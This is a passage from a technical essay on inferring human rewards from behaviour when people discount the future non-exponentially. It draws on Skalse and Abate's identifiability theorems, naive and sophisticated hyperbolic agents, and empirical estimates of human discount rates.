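With exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. Buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), where the term in parentheses is the value of exercising after the purchase. If that value is negative, the membership isn't worth buying, so an optimal exponential discounter doesn't buy one and then stay away from the gym.

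Skalse and Abate mostly consider episodic environments, in which every policy ends within a fixed number of steps. They need this restriction because the hyperbolic discount weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so an agent that received the same positive reward at every step forever would have an infinite return.

### What the behaviour reveals about the reward

To allow for mistakes, Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each agent. The probability of an action is still proportional to exp(βQ), but Q is now the naive, sophisticated or resolute Q-function. The naive Q-function assumes that the agent will follow whatever plan looks best now, and the sophisticated one uses the choices that a sophisticated agent would make later. With β = 1, the naive agent buys a membership 73 percent of the time and the sophisticated agent 27 percent of the time. When they have a membership,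 both exercise 27 percent of the time.

For these two models, the ambiguity in the reward has the same form as under exponential discounting. Two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-naive behaviour exactly when their naive Q-functions satisfy

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. Skalse and Abate call this naive potential shaping, and the corresponding result for Boltzmann-sophisticated agents uses sophisticated potential shaping. Any potential is possible, so the behaviour again leaves one free number per state.

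However, the change in the reward is harder to calculate. Ordinary shaping with a potential at one state alters only the rewards for entering and leaving that state, while naive shaping can also alter the rewards for earlier steps. Suppose the benefits of exercise are worth 18 instead of 30, exercising costs 10 instead of 16, and the membership is free. Buying and exercising is then worth 0 − 10/2 + 18/3 = 1 at the start, and exercising is worth −10 + 18/2 = −1 after the purchase. A naive agent with these rewards behaves like the original one. The price of the membership had to change, even though buying it doesn't lead directly to the benefits, because the weight on a two-step delay, 1/3, isn't the square of the weight on a one-step delay, 1/2.

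For a sophisticated agent, the corresponding rewards are 18, −10 and the original −1. This agent expects to go home after buying, so the later rewards don't affect its first decision. An observer therefore needs to know both the discount function and whether the demonstrator foresees their own changes of mind.

A small change in reward can also sharply change a sophisticated agent's behaviour. If the benefits of exercise are worth slightly less than 32, the agent expects to skip the gym, so buying a membership is worth −1. If they are worth slightly more, the agent expects to exercise, and buying is worth about 1.7. At β = 1, the probability of buying rises from 27 to 84 percent as the benefits cross 32. Evans and colleagues use a sophisticated agent that also anticipates its own random mistakes, which smooths out this jump.

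### Why the resolute case is unsolved

A resolute agent may act differently in the same state at different times. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can take a reward of 2 immediately or a reward of 3 one step later. If the choice comes at the start, the rewards are worth 2 and 3/2, so a resolute agent takes the 2. If the choice comes two steps after the start, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3.

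Two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-resolute behaviour if their Q-functions differ by a potential Φ(s, t) that may depend on time. But the reward itself can't depend on time, so for some potentials no suitable reward function exists. Skalse and Abate leave open which potentials are possible. (Their printed resolute Q-function also omits the weight d(t) on the current reward. Without it, even the resolute agent would skip the gym.)

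The time dependence may help an observer. At the start, the agent in the example gives the later reward half the weight of the immediate one, and two steps later it gives it three quarters of the weight. The observer therefore gets the same two equations as from two exponential demonstrators with the same tastes and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.75. If β and k are known, these equations determine both the immediate and the delayed differences in reward, whereas a naive agent's behaviour in this state would leave the two confounded.

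### Using the reward with another discount function

Theorems 8 and 9 of Skalse and Abate's paper concern an observer who knows the demonstrator's discount function but wants to use the inferred reward with a different one. For example, an adviser might infer people's rewards from choices they made under hyperbolic discounting, then plan for them with exponential discounting.

Theorem 9 applies when two discount functions have different first-step ratios d(1)/d(0). For every reward function, there is then another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. The two reward functions can also have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the demonstrator's first-step ratio. This holds in every non-trivial episodic environment.

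In the gym example, we can add 12 to the reward for buying a membership and subtract 24 from the reward for whatever the agent does next without changing how naive or sophisticated agents behave. At the time of purchase, the agent discounts the later loss by half, so it cancels the gain. At the gym, both options lose 24, so the choice between them stays the same.

For an adviser with γₑ = 0.9, the changes don't cancel, because 12 − 0.9 × 24 = −9.6. Buying and exercising is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9 to the adviser under the original rewards and −0.7 under the altered ones. Both reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly, but the adviser would recommend exercising under the original rewards and staying at home under the altered ones. The altered rewards don't need to be especially large, because 0.5 and 0.9 are far apart.

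The condition on first-step ratios works for naive and sophisticated agents, who measure delay from the current step at every decision. It doesn't always work for resolute agents, although the theorem includes them. A resolute agent who chooses between a sooner and a later reward at step t compares the weights d(t) and d(t+1). Suppose the only such choice comes at step 1, and two resolute agents have the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, 0.8, 0.4. Their first-step ratios are different, but both halve the weight between steps 1 and 2. Any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the first agent therefore also do so in the second.

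Theorem 8 covers discount functions that agree on the first step but differ later. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 has the same first-step ratio as the hyperbolic gym agent. Suppose an agent can leave immediately or walk down a corridor to an exit 10 steps away. Adding 10 to the reward for leaving immediately and 110 to the reward at the far exit doesn't change the hyperbolic agent's choice, because 110/11 = 10. But at γ = 0.5 the extra 110 is worth only about 0.1, so the change strongly favours leaving immediately.

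The theorem guarantees that at least one environment of this kind exists whenever two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur. This is weaker than Theorem 9, which covers nearly all episodic environments. Both theorems also cover hard planning limits.

### When the observer assumes the wrong discount function

Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the algorithm assumes one discount function and the demonstrator uses another. Their earlier theorem covers only a wrong value of γ. No later paper appears to give the corresponding result for a wrong discount function.

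Part of the answer follows from the proof of Theorem 9. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for entering a state and −1/d(1) for leaving it, where d is the demonstrator's discount function. The state is one that the agent can reach by choice and that doesn't come after another such state. A naive or sophisticated demonstrator is indifferent to these two rewards and to their negatives, so the reward function and its negative produce the same behaviour. At any γₑ other than d(1), the two reward functions order policies in opposite ways. As in the proof for exponential discounting, the algorithm must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two demonstrators, whatever discount function it assumes.

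This is again a worst case, but the gym example shows how an ordinary inference goes wrong. Suppose an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with γ̂ = 0.9 and β = 1, and knows that going home is worth 0 and the benefits of exercise are worth 30. The naive agent usually skips the gym, so the observer infers a reward of −28 for exercising instead of the true −16. The agent still usually buys a membership, so the observer infers a reward of 1 for buying it instead of −1. Under the inferred rewards, the best policy at γ = 0.9 is to buy a membership and never use it.

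An exponential model can fit the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents perfectly, because these agents always choose with the same probabilities in a given state, and a Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce any such policy at any γ̂. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator discounts exponentially. A resolute agent's choices in a given state may change with time, which can reveal that its discounting is not exponential.

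### Inferring preferences from people who give in to temptation

Evans and colleagues built naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters into a preference-inference algorithm. In their main example, Alice behaves like a naive agent. She sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who behaves like a sophisticated agent, heads for the same cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop.

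We can infer more about Alice's preferences from her detour than we normally could from a choice of donuts. Suppose she starts three steps from the donut shop and five from the cafe, with k = 1. She sets off for the cafe only if its value divided by 6 exceeds the value of the donuts divided by 4. When she reaches the shop, the cafe is still two steps away, and she stops for donuts only if the cafe's value divided by 3 is less than the value of the donuts. The cafe is therefore worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the donuts.

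The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each of many possible agents is given the observed route. The agents differ in what they value, what they believe, how random their choices are, how steeply they discount, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. Each restaurant has an immediate and a delayed reward, so it can be tempting now and disappointing afterwards.

In one test, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and took Beth's long route to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, where "preferred" means that the cafe gave it more total reward before discounting. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred the donut shop and had to treat the trip to the cafe as noise.

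Evans and colleagues then asked people to make the same inferences.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Rate explanations of one route, after seeing two earlier trips to the cafe | Giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, rated highest |
| 2 | 71 | Explain one route in their own words, with no earlier trips | False beliefs and ordinary preferences cited more often than temptation |
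| 3 | 50 | Say which restaurant the agent prefers after three trips | 54 percent chose the cafe |

In the second experiment, the algorithm and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation. Someone who walks past one donut shop to another may not know that the first one is open, and observing a single route isn't enough to rule this out.

The third experiment gives weaker support than Evans and colleagues suggest. In it, 27 of 50 people chose the restaurant that the agent had visited less often. They report a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, but for 50 people that is about one standard error, and the 95 percent margin is about 14 points. The result is compatible with an even split, but it does show that many people don't just count visits.

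The match between 54 percent and 0.59 also means little, because the first is the share of people who gave an answer and the second is the probability the algorithm assigned to it. More importantly, the agent was fictional and had no true preferences to recover, so the experiments test whether the algorithm's inferences match people's. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

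### Inferring the discount function when the reward is known

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) takes the reward as given and infers the discount function instead.

They start from a rational explanation for hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a promised reward may disappear at any moment, with a constant but unknown risk. If the person knew the risk, they should discount exponentially. If they are unsure of it, they should average over the possibilities, and for a natural family of beliefs the average is a hyperbola:

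S(t) = 1/(1 + t/m)ᵃ

The numbers a and m describe the person's beliefs about the risk. Setting a = 1 gives the earlier formula with k = 1/m. If the reward is still available after a long wait, the risk is probably low, so the person becomes more willing to wait.

Unlike the naive agent at the gym, who has only changed their mind, this person has learned something. Their discounting is measured from a fixed start time, so their policy depends on elapsed time and is in effect resolute.

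In one simulated task, a person can spend their income or put it in a bank account that pays interest. They spend at first because everything may soon end, then begin to invest when the risk seems lower. The two actions must be equally good when the person switches, so the algorithm looks for the discount function that makes their values equal at the observed switching times.

A simplified version shows what these times reveal. With a constant interest rate r and no limit on the balance, the expected remaining time after t is (m + t)/(a − 1), provided a is greater than 1. Investing becomes worthwhile when r times this number reaches 1, so the person switches at

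t = (a − 1)/r − m

One switching time is not enough to determine both a and m. At an interest rate of 0.1, someone with a = 2 and m = 5 switches at time 5, and so does someone with a = 3 and m = 15. At a rate of 0.05, the first switches at time 15 and the second at time 25, so observing them at both rates distinguishes them. Schultheis and colleagues let the interest rate vary, which provides this kind of information.

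Their tests used this task and a second one, in which a point moves along a line between a small near reward and a large distant one. In both tasks, the error was low close to the true values of a and m. The switching times were simulated with some noise, and there were no human participants.

With this method, a mistake about the reward distorts the inferred discounting, which is the opposite of the weakness in inverse reinforcement learning with an assumed γ̂. If the person gets twice as much enjoyment from spending as the observer assumes, they switch at 2(a − 1)/r − m, and the observer infers twice the true value of a − 1.

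Methods like these need an efficient way to compute what an agent with a given discount function would do. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) trains reinforcement learning agents with general discount functions and finds that they reach high returns faster when the policy can depend on elapsed time than with an earlier method that ignored it. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) considers agents that anticipate their own changes of mind. It studies when equilibrium policies exist and how to compute them, using an entropy term like the one in maximum causal entropy.

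Kim and colleagues also depart from exponential discounting, modelling pedestrians and drivers with limited foresight. They prove that ignoring rewards after a fixed number of steps is not equivalent to any change in γ. In their data, measures of the inferred planning depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. This suggests that the depths reflect something real about the participants, but not that the inferred rewards are right.

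### Can choices reveal present bias?

Economists usually use a simpler curve, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The current step has full weight, and later steps have weights bδ, bδ², bδ³ and so on. The long-run discount factor δ works like γ, and b is a present-bias factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the weight of every later step. (Economists write β for b, but β already stands for reliability here.) With b = 0.5 and δ close to 1, buying a gym membership and exercising is worth about −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6 at the start, but after the purchase, exercising is worth about −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1.

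*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the earlier impossibility result to this model. Once the observer fixes the reward for an anchor action, exactly one set of rewards fits a sophisticated agent's choices for each pair of values of b and δ.

Present bias can look like a difference in taste. Suppose the driver from the earlier sections has a present-bias factor b = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, and dinner is worth 4. For an exponential driver, observing ordinary evenings and evenings with one or two extra steps of roadworks was enough to find γ without knowing the value of dinner. For this driver, the same calculation gives the correct δ of 0.9, but a dinner value of 2.8. Because b only appears multiplied by the value of dinner, an exponential model fits every evening perfectly but underestimates how much the driver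 values dinner.

Exclusion restrictions can help here too. Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions normally leave a finite number of possible pairs of b and δ. In a model with three periods, choices in the second period reveal only the product bδ, because bδ is the weight on the one remaining period. The observer needs choices from the first period to separate the two factors.

They also find that b and δ are hard to estimate separately in practice. The data determine the product bδ quite precisely, but b and δ individually much less precisely, because the two play almost interchangeable roles in the equations. Suppose the observer of the present-biased driver knows all the rewards and sees 1,000 ordinary evenings and 1,000 evenings with one extra step. With α = 1, the standard error is about 0.016 for bδ, but 0.036 for δ and 0.042 for b.

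Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtains a single value for each factor from how choices change as a known end date approaches. This requires rewards that stay the same over time and pairs of actions with equal immediate rewards. Tsubota also assumes that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it correctly foresees its own present bias. An observer cannot see this foresight directly because it concerns what the agent expects to do later.

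Procrastination is consistent with any time preferences, including those without present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who must complete a task before a deadline, when the costs and benefits vary randomly from day to day. Even someone without present bias may wait for a better day, and has less reason to wait as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that if the chance of finishing never falls from one day to the next, any values of b and δ can explain the data with a suitable distribution of costs and benefits, whether the person is sophisticated or completely naive.

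Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals, such as taking one apple today over two tomorrow but preferring to wait when both dates are a year away. But *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that reversals can also arise if a person's discount factor varies randomly over time. Suppose it is 0.4 on half of all days and 0.95 on the rest, and the choice is between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.6 a day later. On a 0.4 day, the later reward is worth 0.64, so the person takes the 1. A day ahead, they expect a discount factor of 0.675 on average, so the later reward is worth 1.08 and they plan to wait.

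The length of a step also matters, because b applies to everything after the current step. In *How Soon is Now?*, people showed present bias about money only if the same-day payment came immediately after the experiment. Reddinger (2025) found much stronger present bias when a consequence was certain as well as immediate. A model with one-day steps could therefore miss a bias that operates within minutes.

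Willingness to commit is another possible source of evidence. Abbring and colleagues consider it promising but know of no formal identification method that uses it yet. The sophisticated agent at the gym would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that made it impossible to go home after buying the membership. An exponential discounter has no reason to pay for fewer options. But a naive agent wouldn't pay either, because it expects to exercise anyway, so a refusal to commit doesn't show that someone's preferences are consistent.

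## What follows for inferring human values from behaviour?

To infer someone's values from their behaviour, an algorithm needs that person's discount factor, or at least a range that contains it. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure human discounting for almost half a century, and their estimates still differ widely.

### How impatient are people?

Most researchers report an annual discount rate. Someone with a rate of 20 percent is indifferent between 100 now and 120 in a year, so their annual discount factor is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

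Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, collected every estimate of discount rates they could find from the previous quarter century. The estimates ranged from −6 percent to infinity and, unlike measurements of the speed of light, were not converging over time. Skalse and Abate cite a later review by Percoco and Nijkamp (2009) as evidence of the same wide disagreement.

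Part of the spread in estimated discount rates comes from the length of the delay. In Frederick and colleagues' table, one experiment with delays of 3 to 29 days gave annual rates of at least 3,678 percent, while another with delays of 6 to 57 years gave rates of 0 to 3 percent. A small premium for a short wait becomes enormous when compounded over a year. Someone who wants $11 tomorrow in place of $10 today is asking for 10 percent a day, which would multiply their money more than a quadrillion times in a year.

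In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021) combined 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies. The mean was 80 percent a year and the median 37 percent. They argue that the mean is too high because researchers tend to discard negative estimates, which look like mistakes, but keep very large positive ones. Their preferred correction lowers the mean to 33 percent, and three other methods give 15 to 28 percent. The corrections assume that larger estimates are less precise only because of this selective reporting. Matousek and colleagues acknowledge that this could be false, since many experiments are designed to detect rates near zero and may measure those more precisely.

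They also found that people were less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the choice concerned a loss. Laboratory experiments gave higher discount rates than field experiments, and students seemed less patient than broader samples. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no systematic difference.

Present bias also depends on what people are waiting for. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) used 86 studies to estimate the present-bias factor (b in the previous section) at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. An observer who ignores present bias but gets everything else right would therefore undervalue delayed rewards by about 6 percent for money and 25 percent for other rewards.

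How heavily people discount the future also depends on the amount at stake. Some people prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, looked for this and four other inconsistencies among 13,629 people in 61 countries, and 54 percent showed at least one. The most common, at 40 percent, was discounting gains more heavily than losses. Average patience was highest in Japan and lowest in Argentina, but differences between countries explained no more than 20 percent of the variation in people's scores.

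### What the spread means for γ

Suppose each step is a day. The table converts some annual rates from this literature into daily discount factors.

| Annual rate | Daily γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99987 | 20 years | 61% |
| 15% | 0.99962 | 7 years | 25% |
| 30% | 0.99928 | 4 years | 7% |
| 80% | 0.99839 | 1.7 years | 0.3% |

Annual discount rates of 5 and 30 percent are both realistic guesses. In Denmark, a field experiment published in 2002 found an average rate of 28 percent, and one with 413 adults in 2009 found 5.6 percent. The daily discount factors for 5 and 30 percent differ by only about 0.0006, but the lower rate gives a horizon about five times as long.

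As before, the error grows with the delay. Suppose a person with an annual discount rate of 5 percent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.63 in ten years. An observer who assumes a rate of 30 percent would infer that the later reward is 13.8, about 8.5 times its true value. The observer would overestimate the reward by 24 percent if the delay were a year, and by less than half a percent if it were a week. The disagreement about long-run rates therefore matters a great deal when an observer infers values from choices about education, savings or health. It hardly affects what the observer learns from someone's choice of lunch, though present bias might.

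The default discount factors common in machine learning don't come from these measurements. Kim and colleagues' 2026 study of pedestrians and drivers used γ = 0.99 throughout, which is unremarkable when a step is a fraction of a second. With daily steps, the same γ would mean an annual discount rate of about 3,800 percent. For it to match an annual rate of 5 percent, each step would have to last about 75 days.

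### Is impatience a value or a mistake?

An observer who knew someone's discount factor exactly would still have to decide whether to use it when acting on their behalf. Suppose a person who discounts at 30 percent a year can have a reward of 1 now or 5 in ten years. They value the later reward at 0.36, so they take the 1. An adviser who discounts the same rewards at 5 percent a year values the later one at 3.1 and recommends waiting. The theorems of Skalse and Abate give no reason to prefer one γₑ to another.

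One view is that impatience is part of what a person values. People care about when things happen as well as what happens, and an adviser who overrides this substitutes someone else's preferences for theirs. Apparent impatience may also be a sensible response to circumstances. Ruggeri and colleagues found stronger discounting where inflation was very high, and argue that choosing the immediate reward in a bad financial environment is rational. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used survey data from 79,273 people in 76 countries and found that impatience was about the same from age 15 to 65 but greater among older people, who have fewer years left to collect a delayed reward.

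These examples support respecting the person's choices, but they don't show that the reasons for those choices belong in γ. If someone takes money now because inflation will make it worthless later, the inflation belongs in the model of the environment. When the inflation ends, they will want to wait, but an adviser who has attributed their choice to a fixed preference for earlier rewards will wrongly expect them to keep taking the money now.

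The opposing view is that at least some impatience is a mistake, and the best evidence for this is that people try to overcome it. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who pours vodka down the drain so that they can't drink it tomorrow. People who break a diet often recognise at the time that they are acting against their own interest. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) also lists an inability to forecast the future accurately among the possible causes of discounting. If someone neglects their pension because they can't imagine being old, imagining it better might change their mind, so it would be odd to treat the neglect as one of their values.

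Frederick and colleagues point out that farsighted selves often try to control shortsighted ones, but never the reverse. This asymmetry suggests, but can't establish, that the farsighted self has the better claim. A self that cares only about today has no reason to control tomorrow's choices, so the asymmetry would exist even if immediate pleasures deserved full weight.

The evidence of self-control also counts mainly against present bias. An exponential discounter at 30 percent never changes their mind, so they have no need to hide the vodka. The adviser could therefore compromise by removing the present-bias factor b and keeping the long-run factor δ. For the driver with b = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the detour to the shop is worth −1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.52, which is less than the 2 from going straight home, so the driver goes home. Without b the detour is worth 2.6, and the adviser recommends the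 shop. But someone who thinks steady impatience is also a mistake will want to raise δ too. In the "planner-doer" model that Frederick and colleagues describe, the farsighted planner cares equally about the present and the future, which amounts to γₑ = 1.

When a decision affects other people, a person's own impatience is a weaker guide to how much later outcomes should count, because wanting dinner tonight is no reason to care less about someone else's dinner next year. Cohen and colleagues note that ethicists disagree about whether pure time preference, which means discounting an outcome only because it comes later and not because one might die first, can be justified at all.

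Correcting a person's impatience also requires more information than respecting it. An adviser who respects it only has to get γ̂ right, while one who corrects it must also deal with the ambiguity from potential shaping.

Take the hurried driver, whose discount factor is 0.5. The driver's behaviour shows that the detour is worth 1 and going straight home is worth 2. If dinner is worth D, the drive to the shop must be worth 1 − 0.5D, and every value of D fits equally well. An adviser with γₑ = 0.9 values the detour at

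(1 − 0.5D) + 0.9D = 1 + 0.4D

If D is 4, this is 2.6 and the driver should go to the shop. If D is 0, it is 1 and the driver should go home. The driver behaves the same way in both cases, so the adviser can't tell from the behaviour whether there is any mistake to correct.

### Can an observer separate biases from values?

Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult, because any model of human behaviour will always be somewhat misspecified. They advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously for this purpose and checking the learned rewards carefully.

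An obvious response is to learn people's biases from the same behaviour as their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that this can't work without further assumptions. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns rewards into actions. Suppose a driver goes straight home every evening. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

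| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well, with γ = 0.9 | A strong dislike of shops |
| Plans well, with γ = 0.5 | −1 for the drive to the shop, 4 for dinner, 2 for going straight home |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else |
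| Goes straight home regardless of the reward | 0 for everything |

The last three are absurd as accounts of a person, and the third and fourth assign opposite goals. Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, doesn't rule them out. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the driver's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a plain description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is such a description plus a line or two, so it is nearly as simple as any explanation that fits can be. Skalse and Abate call these explanations degenerate solutions, and note that a learner which looks for the simplest combination of planner and reward will always face them.

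The log-probability reward from the earlier sections is a similar case. At γ̂ = 0, it describes someone who cares only about immediate reward and enjoys an action more the more likely they are to take it. Observing more of their behaviour in the same environment would not refute this description.

The argument rules out learning everything from behaviour and simplicity alone. It does not rule out learning by an observer who already knows something about people, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that assumptions about people are needed. How much the observer needs to know is a practical question. The simulations described earlier are fairly encouraging, since a roughly correct model of a person was often good enough.

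In the hurried driver example, the adviser needs some knowledge of the reward as well as the bias. Suppose the adviser knows that the driver's discount factor is between 0.4 and 0.55 and that the drive to the shop is worth −1. Since the detour is worth 1 to the driver, dinner must be worth between 3.6 and 5. At γₑ = 0.9 the detour is then worth between 2.3 and 3.5, so the shop is the right advice throughout the range. If the adviser knows the discount factor exactly but knows nothing about the value of the drive or the dinner, the right advice remains unknown. The observers in the encouraging simulations also had some knowledge of the reward, since they chose from a few possible rewards or had only one number to infer.

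Some of this knowledge could come from observing other people whose rewards are known, although Shah and colleagues found biases hard to learn in practice. A bias learned from one group must also hold for the group it is applied to, which is doubtful for patience because it varies widely within countries.

### Measuring time preferences separately

If behaviour can't reveal γ, a researcher could measure it in a separate experiment and give the result to the algorithm. The usual experiment offers people a choice between money now and more money later. Cohen and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the empirical papers they surveyed used this method, but they doubt that it measures time preference.

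γ applies to reward, but the experiment measures how people discount money. Money can be saved or borrowed, so a person with access to a bank should compare the offer with the interest rate, however impatient they are. Few people seem to do this. Frederick and colleagues observe that interest can't explain why someone with thousands of dollars in an account paying 4 percent would prefer $100 today to $150 in a year.

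Twice as much money may bring less than twice as much enjoyment. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year appears to have a discount rate of 100 percent. But if their enjoyment grows with the square root of the amount, $200 is only 1.41 times as enjoyable as $100, and their discount rate for enjoyment is 41 percent.

Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive also raises the measured discount rate. A perfectly patient person who thinks that one promise in ten fails each year behaves as if their annual discount factor were 0.9. If the algorithm's model of the environment already includes the risk of failure, setting γ̂ = 0.9 counts that risk twice.

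A measurement should therefore use the same kind of reward as the behaviour it is meant to explain. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments that do this by offering, for example, one spoonful of ice cream now or two at a specific later date. But a result for ice cream may not apply to health or work. Methods also vary between laboratories. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* found seven procedures for calculating discount rates or indifference points in 16 studies.

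Existing measures of discounting predict real behaviour poorly. Cohen and colleagues report that they almost always explain less than 5 percent of the differences between people in behaviour that involves trade-offs over time. The measures could still be accurate, because people also differ in their rewards, and even a perfect measure of γ would leave those differences unexplained. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* gives more direct evidence of a mismatch. It compared people's answers to hypothetical now-or-later questions with their tendency to neglect delayed feedback in a learning task. In one experiment, only the choice between today and one month was significantly related to that tendency, and in another, none of the choices were.

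National averages are easier to obtain. *Universal time preference* combines several international surveys into a single patience score for each country, and finds that English-speaking countries and those in Central and Northern Europe are generally the most patient. But people in the same country differ so much that a national average is a poor substitute for measuring an individual's patience.

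The longer the delay before a reward, the more precisely the observer has to measure the person's discount rate. If the true rate is 5 percent, the observer can keep the error in the inferred reward below 10 percent while being wrong about the rate by about 10 percentage points for a reward one year away, but only by about 1 point for a reward ten years away. A careful experiment might achieve the first level of precision, but the second is not achievable when different corrections of the same 927 estimates give averages from 15 to 33 percent.

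### Keeping several discount factors in play

An observer who doesn't know γ can keep a range of values and infer a separate reward for each. The true γ is then among the possibilities, and the observer is less likely to be confidently wrong.

Each discount factor has to stay paired with the reward inferred from it. For the person who is indifferent between 1 now and a larger reward in ten years, the later reward is 1.63 if the discount rate is 5 percent and 13.8 if it is 30 percent. If the two rates seem equally likely and the observer averages the rewards and the rates separately, the result is a reward of 7.7 and a rate of 17.5 percent. Those averages make the later reward worth 1.5 today, although the person's indifference implies that it is worth 1.

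The table shows what each pair predicts when the delay changes.

| Delay | Worth today at 5%, with a reward of 1.63 | Worth today at 30%, with a reward of 13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.28 | 3.71 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The pairs give the same prediction for the choice the observer saw but different predictions for other choices. Any average over them will depend mostly on the impatient pair for shorter delays and on the patient pair for longer ones.

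If the reward is known and only the discount rate is uncertain, the lower rate has more influence on the average weight given to a future reward as the delay grows. If annual rates of 5 and 30 percent are equally likely, the average weight corresponds to an annual rate of 16 percent over one year, 11 percent over ten years and 6.5 percent over fifty.

Dong and colleagues show how much this can matter. They calculated the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more tonne, separately for each survey respondent's preferences, and the results averaged $30.5 per tonne of carbon. When they averaged the preferences first, the cost was $5.4. A minority of patient people accounts for most of the difference. The figures are uncertain because the survey measured patience only as an index, which they converted into discount rates using a separate survey of about 200 economists.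 In alternative versions of the calculation, the ratio between the two costs ranged from 2.7 to 195.

To narrow the range, the observer needs either assumptions about the reward, like those in the earlier section on learning γ, or other data.

### Asking people to compare outcomes

Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of information, and cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018) as an example. One such source is people's stated preferences between outcomes. Whether these preferences remove the ambiguity depends on what people are asked to compare.

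If an observer asks the patient driver to compare two whole evenings, one spent going straight home and one that includes the shop, the driver compares 2 with −1 + 4γ, as when choosing a route, so the observer learns nothing new from the answer. More generally, an observer can't detect potential shaping with the person's own γ from comparisons between futures that begin in the same state, so the ambiguity of these comparisons depends on γ, just as the ambiguity of behaviour does.

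Comparisons between single events avoid this. The observer could ask how coming home with dinner compares with coming home without it, if either happened right now. There is no delay, so γ doesn't affect the answer. If the observer knows that going straight home is worth 2, the answers to such questions can show that dinner is worth 4 and the drive to the shop −1. The driver's behaviour shows that the detour is worth 2.6, so −1 + 4γ = 2.6 and γ = 0.9. Statements and behaviour together can therefore identify both the reward and the discount factor.

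This relies on the driver answering the question as intended. When people judge an event, they may find it hard to ignore what usually follows. If the driver thinks of the drive to the shop as the start of a good evening and rates it at 2.6, the observer solves 2.6 + 4γ = 2.6 and concludes that γ = 0, so a patient person would seem to have no concern for the future.

Another option is to compare short clips of behaviour and add up the rewards in each without discounting. Over a few seconds, discounting is negligible at any of the annual rates in the table above. Shaping with γ = 1 changes the total for a clip by Φ(end) − Φ(start), so an observer can detect it by comparing clips that start and end in different places. But short clips don't show the distant consequences that matter most in decisions about health or savings. To learn how people value those consequences, an observer has to ask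 about outcomes that people have not yet experienced and may be unable to imagine well.

Stated preferences are also sensitive to wording, as the different treatment of gains and losses shows. But Matousek and colleagues found that real and hypothetical rewards give similar discount rates, which suggests that people's answers are not much less reliable than their choices in the same experiment.

### Acting cautiously on an uncertain reward

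The remaining remedy is to assume that the inferred reward may be wrong and limit the harm from acting on it. Skalse and Abate mention several algorithms that choose a policy on this assumption. A simple version picks the policy whose worst result across all plausible reward functions is the least bad.

For the hurried driver, suppose the adviser uses γₑ = 0.9 and knows only that dinner is worth between 0 and 4. The detour is then worth between 1 and 2.6, while going straight home is always worth 2. The cautious choice is to go straight home, which is what the driver already does. If dinner is worth 4, the driver loses 0.6 every evening by doing so. When the evidence is ambiguous, caution therefore tends to leave people's impatience as it is, even if the adviser believes that impatience is a mistake, so it isn't neutral between the two views of impatience.

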